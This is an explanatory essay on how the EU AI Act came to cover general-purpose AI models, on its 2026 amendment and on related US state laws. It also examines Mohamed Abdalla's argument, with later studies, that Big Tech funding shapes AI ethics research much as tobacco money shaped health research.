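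Moës had said the EU intended to pass a law within the Commission's five-year term, and it did. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 and the EU published the final version on 12 July 2024, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025).

The first draft of the AI Act did little to address concerns about AGI. It regulated AI systems according to the risks of their intended use, which left no obvious place for models with many possible uses. Boine and Rolnick (2023), in *General Purpose AI systems in the AI Act*, compared later attempts to include these models to fitting a square peg into a round hole. Legislators kept the original framework and had to build around it, an example of path dependence before the law had passed.

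The Council, which represents the member states, first named general-purpose AI in an exemption. Open Future's *Slovenian presidency proposal to exclude GPAI from scope* (2021) describes a text from that November that excluded such systems unless someone used them in a high-risk application. In *How do they define general purpose AI systems?*, a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum called the change a "double-edged sword". It would exempt the systems that most needed checking, but also create a category to which legislators could later attach rules.

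FLI's *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* (2022) offered draft articles that would make developers assess foreseeable misuse, keep looking for new risks and register their systems. An outside body would also take part in an assessment before release. FLI's reasoning, which was close to Brown's, was that software can move into new areas much faster than the EU can pass laws, so the Act should cover general-purpose systems by default. For people with no interest in AGI, FLI also argued that if the Act exempted the mostly American developers, small European companies that built on their models would have to do all the work of complying.

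The French Council presidency proposed requirements for these systems that May, as Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, French EU Council Presidency defines requirements for general purpose systems* reports. But the Council's final position left it to the Commission to define the requirements later, according to Open Future's *The Council adopts common position on the AI Act*.

Then ChatGPT surprised legislators. *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024) identifies Parliament's text of June 2023 as the first to take full account of general-purpose AI. The subject was among the most controversial in the final negotiations, which ended that December after a 36-hour session.

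During those negotiations, The Future Society's *Heavy is the Head that Wears the Crown* (2023) proposed tiers of duties, using the computing power used to train a model as a rough guide to its risk. Only about ten providers of the most advanced models would have faced the full set. The final Act has a similar structure. Every provider of a general-purpose model must meet transparency requirements, and those whose models pose systemic risks must also test them and keep them secure. The Act doesn't include the outside assessment before release that FLI had wanted.

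news.am, retelling a Politico report, credited FLI with influencing some of the Act's most controversial parts, with Google and Microsoft on the losing side. But critics of AI's present harms wanted much the same thing. The AI Now Institute published a brief by Timnit Gebru and other researchers, signed by more than 50 others, that opposed any exemption for general-purpose AI. ChatGPT probably mattered more than any of these groups, since the Council was still putting off the hard questions when ChatGPT appeared, as Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023) describes. Still, FLI and The Future Society had detailed proposals ready when politicians suddenly needed them, which is roughly what Moës had said early involvement would achieve.

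Moës's career also fits the experience argument. According to SCAI's *Nicolas MOES* (2025), he became The Future Society's executive director, worked on the drafting and enforcement of the AI Act, and joined the European and international committees that write AI standards. FLI runs a widely used website on the Act and says the site's newsletter has more than 40,000 subscribers.

Some of the safety wording that Moës hoped for is now in the EU AI Act. The European Commission's *Recital 110* lists "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" among the risks of general-purpose models, along with models that copy themselves. A recital guides how courts and officials read a law but imposes no duties. Legislators added this wording after the technology had changed, rather than inheriting it from an earlier text as Moës had described. His prediction about copying from earlier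 texts can be properly tested only when the EU writes a successor to the Act.

AGI risk has also become easier to raise in Brussels. PauseAI's *EU parliamentarians acknowledge the catastrophic risks of artificial intelligence* describes a discussion between members of the European Parliament and campaigners, including FLI's Risto Uuk.

### Reopening the law

Brown's estimate of five to ten years before governments return to a subject was much too long for AI. Meyer (2025) reported that by March 2025, lawmakers who had helped write the Act feared the Commission would weaken it under pressure from American companies and the Trump administration. Carnegie Endowment (2025) described a wider shift in the EU from regulation towards innovation. FLI opposed weakening the Act, and its *Protect the EU AI Act* warned that the US could end up setting global safety standards instead.

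The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) reports that Parliament approved the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amendment to the AI Act, in June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. The amendment entered into force on 27 July, two years after the Act's publication. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) called it the first substantive amendment to the Act and warned companies not to mistake it for a broad pause.

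The amendment delayed the rules for high-risk uses such as hiring, education and credit by 16 months, to December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products by 12 months, to August 2028. One reason was that Europe's standards bodies had twice missed the deadline for the technical standards that companies need. As *Digital Omnibus on AI* explains, the amendment withdrew nothing already in force, so the rules for general-purpose models, which had applied since August 2025, survived. It also added prohibitions on "nudifying" tools and the creation of child sexual abuse material. Brown had said that legislators were unlikely to remove safety provisions once they were in a law, and so far he has been right, though two years is a short time.

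In the United States, California again acted first. Its SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days. It also protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires published frameworks but sets a 72-hour deadline for reports, according to The Paypers (2026) in *New York RAISE Act*. A similar Illinois law takes effect at the same time. Morrison Foerster (2026), in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028.

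The later laws keep the core of California's and make it stricter, which looks like a Sacramento effect among American states. There is less sign of a Brussels effect, since all three laws deal with a small number of developers, while the EU's AI Act also covers thousands of ordinary uses.

An early law can also make mistakes permanent. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the AI Act overregulates and asks too much of high-risk systems, and that the amendment only gave more time without fixing this. If so, the EU reopened its law and still kept the parts that most needed changing. Leung had worried about this, which is one half of the Collingridge dilemma. Moës and Brown had no way to make only the good parts of a first law last. Evergreen wording helps somewhat, because officials can adapt a broad rule without new legislation, but it leaves companies less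 certain about what the rule requires.

*Radical Optionality*, an essay on governing transformative AI, argues that governments should build institutions now, even without settling the rules, because institutions take a long time to develop and waiting for certainty may leave too little time. The EU AI Act did some of this by creating an AI Office, which the Future of Life Institute (2023) had asked for, and a panel of independent experts. The Future Society's *TFS supports the approval of the EU AI Act* (2024) praised both as ways to keep the law up to date.

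## Mohamed Abdalla on Big Tech's influence over AI research

Moës and Brown thought that whoever advised governments early would influence the law for years, and Mohamed Abdalla was worried about who paid those advisers. He and Moustafa Abdalla of Harvard Medical School had just written *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2020). It compares how large technology companies fund universities with what tobacco companies did from the 1950s onwards.

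At the start of the Future of Life Institute's *Mohamed Abdalla on Big Tech, Ethics-washing, and the Threat on Academic Integrity* (2020), Perry warned that regular listeners might find some of the opinions controversial or inflammatory. He added that the institute supported hearing a wide range of views and took no formal position on these.

Abdalla asked listeners to imagine a health policy conference with more than 10,000 researchers, where people discussed the harms of smoking and tobacco companies were the main sponsors. He thought nobody in public health would accept this. A World Health Organization treaty even requires governments to protect tobacco policy from the industry. But technology companies are the main sponsors of the big machine learning conferences, where people discuss the ethics of AI, and he wanted anyone who saw no problem with that to explain the difference.

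### Four tactics

Tobacco companies began funding academic research in the 1950s on the advice of a public relations firm, after press reports linked smoking to lung cancer. Litigation later revealed that they had privately accepted the link while funding research to cast doubt on it. Abdalla and Abdalla identify four aims behind the funding and match each to something technology companies have done.

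| Aim | Tobacco | Technology |
|---|---|---|
| Appear responsible | The industry's research council gave grants to universities, and lawyers showed jurors a list of the recipients at a trial in 1990 | Google, Facebook and others founded the Partnership on AI with universities and civil liberties groups, but insiders said the non-profits had no power in it |
| Influence universities and events | Imperial Tobacco withheld money from a Toronto law conference after students helped bring charges against a pharmacy chain for selling tobacco to a minor | Google planned and sponsored a conference to change policymakers' views on antitrust, and invited a token critic |
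| Steer research questions | The industry sought out research that blamed lung cancer on other things, such as keeping pet birds | Research on fairness mostly looks for technical fixes, which suits the companies' view of social problems |
| Find receptive academics | Philip Morris looked for European scientists with no tobacco ties to testify against rules on secondhand smoke | Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, took advice on which AI ethicists his foundation should fund |

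Ethics-washing means funding ethics research to look responsible instead of changing harmful conduct. The paper's title refers to Project Whitecoat, Philip Morris's search for friendly scientists, but replaces the white coat with a grey hoodie, which computer scientists are more likely to wear.

The evidence about technology companies is much weaker. Courts forced the tobacco companies to hand over their internal documents, while Abdalla had to rely on a few leaks and press investigations. The comparison is weakest on research questions. Tobacco lawyers refused to fund any proposal that accepted that nicotine was addictive, but Abdalla had no document showing a technology company doing anything similar. He admitted that the scale of the problem was unclear, but asked whether people had to wait for more leaks before worrying.

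Abdalla also gave an example he considered weak. A George Mason University professor whose research Google had indirectly funded criticized antitrust action against Google and then joined the Federal Trade Commission, which dropped its case against the company. Google dismissed the report that raised this, on the grounds that Oracle, another technology company, had largely funded the group behind it. Abdalla liked this reply because Google was itself arguing that a technology company's money makes research suspect.

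The industries also differ. Perry pointed out that tobacco companies could only delay their decline, because there was no responsible version of their business, whereas society will always have technology. He wondered if that gave technology companies a real reason to behave well. Abdalla thought it did, but only where good behavior didn't reduce profits. For example, when Facebook says people can't moderate all its content, it means they can't while the company stays profitable. A company that gives up profits for the public good will also fall behind competitors that don't.

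### Influence without bad intent

Abdalla assumed that nearly everyone involved meant well, and his argument doesn't depend on anyone being corrupt. Senior employees usually hand out a company's grants, and people rarely stay long enough to become senior unless they agree with the company's outlook. They therefore find proposals that fit this outlook more convincing. Academics need grants to get hired and promoted, so they adjust their research questions to what companies fund, and the next applicants learn from their success.

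Exposure to technology companies has a similar effect. Doctoral students who intern at them may absorb the companies' ideas about ethics before developing their own. Abdalla had interned at Google and said he couldn't claim to be a clean slate.

Abdalla wanted universities or governments to make rules for everyone about taking Big Tech's money, rather than have individual researchers refuse it. If only the most principled researchers refused, they would lose jobs and promotions to people with fewer scruples, and their views would die out.

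*The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) describes "industrial selection", in which a company influences research without changing any researcher's mind. The company funds researchers whose honest views already suit it and doesn't interfere with their work. Suppose 100 researchers each publish one paper a year, and half of them think a product is harmless. If the company funds 25 of that half, and each of the 25 can now publish three papers a year, that half produces 100 papers and the other half 50. A policymaker who counts papers will see a two-to-one majority, although researchers are still evenly split.

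Abdalla made a similar point about policymakers, who mainly listen to industry, academics and the public. If industry picks the academics, it supplies two of the three voices.

### The faculty study

Abdalla and Abdalla wanted to find out how common financial ties to Big Tech were. After discussions and a vote among colleagues, they defined Big Tech as 14 companies, including Google, Facebook, Microsoft, Huawei and OpenAI. They then searched the websites and CVs of 267 computer science professors at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley. The percentages below cover only professors who had published enough information.

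| Group | Had received a Big Tech grant or award | Had any financial tie, including past jobs and graduate funding |
|---|---|---|
| All 267 professors | 77 of 149 (52%) | 125 of 148 (84%) |
| 135 who work on AI | 48 of 83 (58%) | 75 of 85 (88%) |
| 49 with a paper on AI ethics | 19 of 33 (58%) | 32 of 33 (97%) |

Abdalla gave Perry the same percentages, and they also appear in the version published at a conference in 2021. But he wrongly described the 52% and 84% as shares of all computer science faculty. Of all 267 professors, 29% had a documented grant and 47% had a documented tie. Funding is unknown for 118 of them, so the true share with grants could be anywhere from 29% to 73%. The 97% figure could be as low as 65%.

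The table also contains no evidence that companies single out ethicists for grants, since professors who work on AI in general received them at the same rate. Ethicists were more likely to have some kind of tie to the companies, but that comparison is based on only 33 people. The categories are also broad, since one paper was enough to classify someone as an ethics researcher and an internship decades ago counted as much as a current job.

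Conference sponsorship was easier to establish. At least two Big Tech companies had sponsored NeurIPS, the largest machine learning conference, at its highest level every year since 2015, and more than five had done so in recent years. Over five years, all but one of the conference's ethics workshops had at least one organizer affiliated with Big Tech, and four heads of AI at big banks organized the other. FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability, had taken money from Google in all three of its years and from Microsoft and Facebook in two.

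All this is good evidence of exposure to Big Tech money, but it doesn't show that the money changed anyone's findings, because the study never compared the work of funded and unfunded researchers. People had made such comparisons in tobacco research and found that industry-sponsored symposia were more skewed and of lower quality. Abdalla said the same comparison was impossible for AI because every event had Big Tech sponsors. But his data included 72 professors with no recorded Big Tech grant, and someone could compare their papers with those of the 77 who had received one.

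Critics told Abdalla that researchers know who pays them and can allow for it, and that some company researchers openly criticize their employers' technology. He answered that research in other fields shows that funding has a bad effect even when people know about it, and that he saw no reason to think AI ethicists were harder to influence than other ethicists.

Two weeks after the interview came out, Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's team on AI ethics, left the company in a dispute over a paper about problems with large language models. Bak-Coleman and colleagues say Google fired Gebru for refusing to retract the paper, while Google said she had resigned. Either way, the episode weakened the argument that company researchers are free to criticize. It is less relevant to professors, who have tenure and other sources of money.

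### Does the money change results?

In some other fields, industry funding seems to affect what studies conclude. Bosten and Kleinberg (2025), in *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024*, cite an analysis of nutrition research in which studies funded entirely by industry were about seven times as likely to reach favorable conclusions as studies with no industry funding. They also cite ample similar evidence from medicine. Nobody seems to have run a comparable test on AI research.

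The closest study is *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026), which covers 295 articles in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. About half had an author who had recently worked with, worked for or taken money from Meta, X, Google or Microsoft. Articles with these ties received about twice as much attention as the rest. The ties were especially common in research on people who share misinformation and rare in research on how the platforms work, the research most likely to find the companies at fault.

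One would expect this if companies were steering research questions, but the study can't show whether they changed researchers' interests or chose researchers who already had suitable ones. It also didn't compare results on the same topic.

Company research on social media shows one way results could change without fraud. Bak-Coleman and colleagues compare the statistical standards in several studies by Meta. A study of benefits to users' well-being used a 10% significance threshold. Work on the 2020 election, which Meta did with outside academics, used a 5% threshold and corrected for the number of tests. It estimated that leaving the platform reduced votes for Trump by 2.6%, but the corrected p-value was 7.6%, so the result wasn't significant, though it would have been under the threshold used for benefits. The stricter standard is good practice, and the teams may have had different reasons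 for their choices. But a reader who saw only the headline findings would think the benefits were better established than the harm.

### Later measurements of industry's share

Abdalla returned to the subject with a larger study of research on language processing, the field behind chatbots. In *The Elephant in the Room*, Abdalla, Wahle and colleagues (2023) examined 78,187 papers and found that the share with an author from one of the 100 largest listed technology companies rose from 5% in 2017 to 14% in 2022. They also looked up 681 authors from a leading conference in 2022. Of the professors among them with information online, 66% had received industry funding. The figure was 72% in the US, 69% in China and 38% in Europe, which suggests that national policy or culture partly shapes how much professors depend on companies.

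Bosten and Kleinberg put industry's share of language papers at 36% in 2022, compared with Abdalla's 14%. Much of the gap probably comes from different definitions, because Bosten and Kleinberg counted authors from any company, including OpenAI, which Abdalla's list of publicly traded companies left out. The share was still more than a third in 2024.

Company funding looks less common when counted by paper instead of by professor. Gnewuch and Ruas (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, searched the acknowledgments of papers at ten leading AI conferences. The share that acknowledged company funding rose from 4% in 2016 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022. Between 2018 and 2022, public bodies and non-profits funded about five times as many papers as companies did. Both this and the faculty study can be right, since a professor with one Google grant in a long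 career counts as funded in the faculty study but may have written dozens of papers without company money. Still, the lower shares suggest that "half of professors" overstates how much research companies pay for directly. However, acknowledgments miss some funding, and the ten conferences didn't include NeurIPS.

Companies do much of the research on AI safety themselves. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, collected 1,178 safety and reliability papers that five companies and six American universities published between January 2020 and March 2025. The companies wrote 383 of them, about a third, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received far more citations for this work than any of the universities. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) points out that such counts leave out research that companies don't publish,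 for instance because it would help a competitor.

Strauss and colleagues found that the companies concentrated on aligning and testing models before release. Only 4% of their papers on generative AI dealt with high-risk areas of everyday use, such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion. The universities' share was only slightly higher, at 6%, so company incentives can't be the whole explanation. Outside researchers also lack data on how people use the products.

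They blame both commercial motives and the influence of people worried about existential risk, who see the model itself as the source of danger. This is awkward for FLI's audience, because if companies prefer to fund questions that don't threaten their current products, research on the dangers of future AI may benefit. That makes plentiful funding for a question poor evidence of its importance, though it doesn't make the dangers less real.

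### Disclosure and sequestration

Conflicts of interest are usually handled through disclosure, and Abdalla wanted every researcher to post a full funding history online, mainly because missing information had been the biggest obstacle to his study. In 2023, he and colleagues called for a central database of financial ties. But he thought disclosure only made people aware of a problem, because researchers still had the same incentives and nobody had shown that readers could correct for them.

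Disclosure often doesn't happen either. In the social media study, Bak-Coleman and colleagues found an industry tie in 49% of articles, but only 20% of articles disclosed one. Of the articles that declared no competing interests, 42% had a tie. Bosten and Kleinberg noted that the main association for language research didn't require authors to state their conflicts, and thought a simple statement or checkbox would help a lot. Abdalla would probably agree that it was worth adding but doubt that it would help much.

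Abdalla preferred sequestration, which means removing the financial ties between an industry and the researchers who study it. AI ethics would become a department separate from computer science, as bioethics is separate from medicine, and nobody in it could have a relationship with tech companies. The companies could still pay for technical work, such as better optimization algorithms. Abdalla and Abdalla also wanted each university to publish its position on company funding, so that it would have to defend that position, and they wanted computer scientists to seek out people who disagree with them. Abdalla also suggested fairer corporate taxes, so that governments could afford to replace the companies' grants.

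Staffing such a department would be hard. Of the 33 ethics researchers with known histories, only one had no tie to Big Tech. A strict test would exclude Abdalla himself and some of the people who study industry influence. Two of the researchers behind the social media study, for example, disclosed that their university center has received money from Microsoft. A more practical rule would ban new money and only require researchers to disclose past ties.

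Separation could also leave researchers poorly informed by cutting off their access to the most capable models and the records of how people use them, both of which companies control. To address this, Strauss and colleagues suggest requiring companies to give academics limited samples of data and accredited auditors more, while regulators could demand records.

### The race with China

Late in the interview, Perry turned to transformative AI. He raised the argument that any regulation of American companies would help China win the race to build more powerful systems, and said this meme needed to be combated. Abdalla called it "the Eric Schmidt argument", though neither man cited anything Schmidt had said. Abdalla offered two replies without saying which he believed.

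The first was that a real race to AGI would justify more state control. If Google and Huawei were racing to build nuclear weapons, nobody would wait for one to succeed before stepping in. The government would fund the research itself, and might nationalize it or decide who could do it. This is a good reply to a company that wants no regulation at all, but it doesn't help much with safety, because a state project could race just as recklessly. Perry raised part of this problem, pointing out that someone who believed in the race would welcome rules to stop China stealing secrets and oppose any that slowed the work.

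Abdalla's second reply was that the companies' hiring undercut their claim that their work was vital to national security. They opposed Trump's limits on visas for skilled workers. If the work were so sensitive, he argued, they would want to keep foreigners out, as the rocket industry does.

This argument is weaker, because a company can believe without contradiction that regulation would slow it down and that foreign researchers speed it up. Ding had made much the same point about Google's laboratories in China. The Manhattan Project, the obvious precedent for Abdalla's nuclear comparison, depended on émigrés such as Enrico Fermi and Hans Bethe. Even American rules on rocket technology allow permanent residents to work on it, so there are options between open hiring and a ban. A better test of whether companies believe their own security argument is how carefully they vet staff and protect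 their secrets.

Abdalla ended by saying that it might be too late to protect the first round of AI legislation from industry influence, but that independence would matter more for longer-term problems.

### FLI's own funding

Neither Perry nor Abdalla mentioned who funded FLI. Most of its money has come from people who became rich through technology. FLI announced in 2015 that Elon Musk had donated $10 million, which it used for grants to AI safety researchers. Later that year, Musk helped found OpenAI, one of the 14 companies on Abdalla's list. Jaan Tallinn, who co-founded FLI, was a founding engineer of Skype and an early investor in DeepMind. FLI has also disclosed that Vitalik Buterin, a co-creator of the Ethereum network, gave it cryptocurrency worth hundreds of millions of dollars in 2021, after the interview.

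These donors are individuals, and FLI has opposed Google and Microsoft over the EU's AI Act, so it would be wrong to treat it as an industry group. But Abdalla's argument about well-meaning funders applies to any organization with strong views and money to give away. FLI's grants help people who take the dangers of advanced AI seriously to build careers. By Abdalla's standard, researchers should list grants from FLI as well as those from Google.
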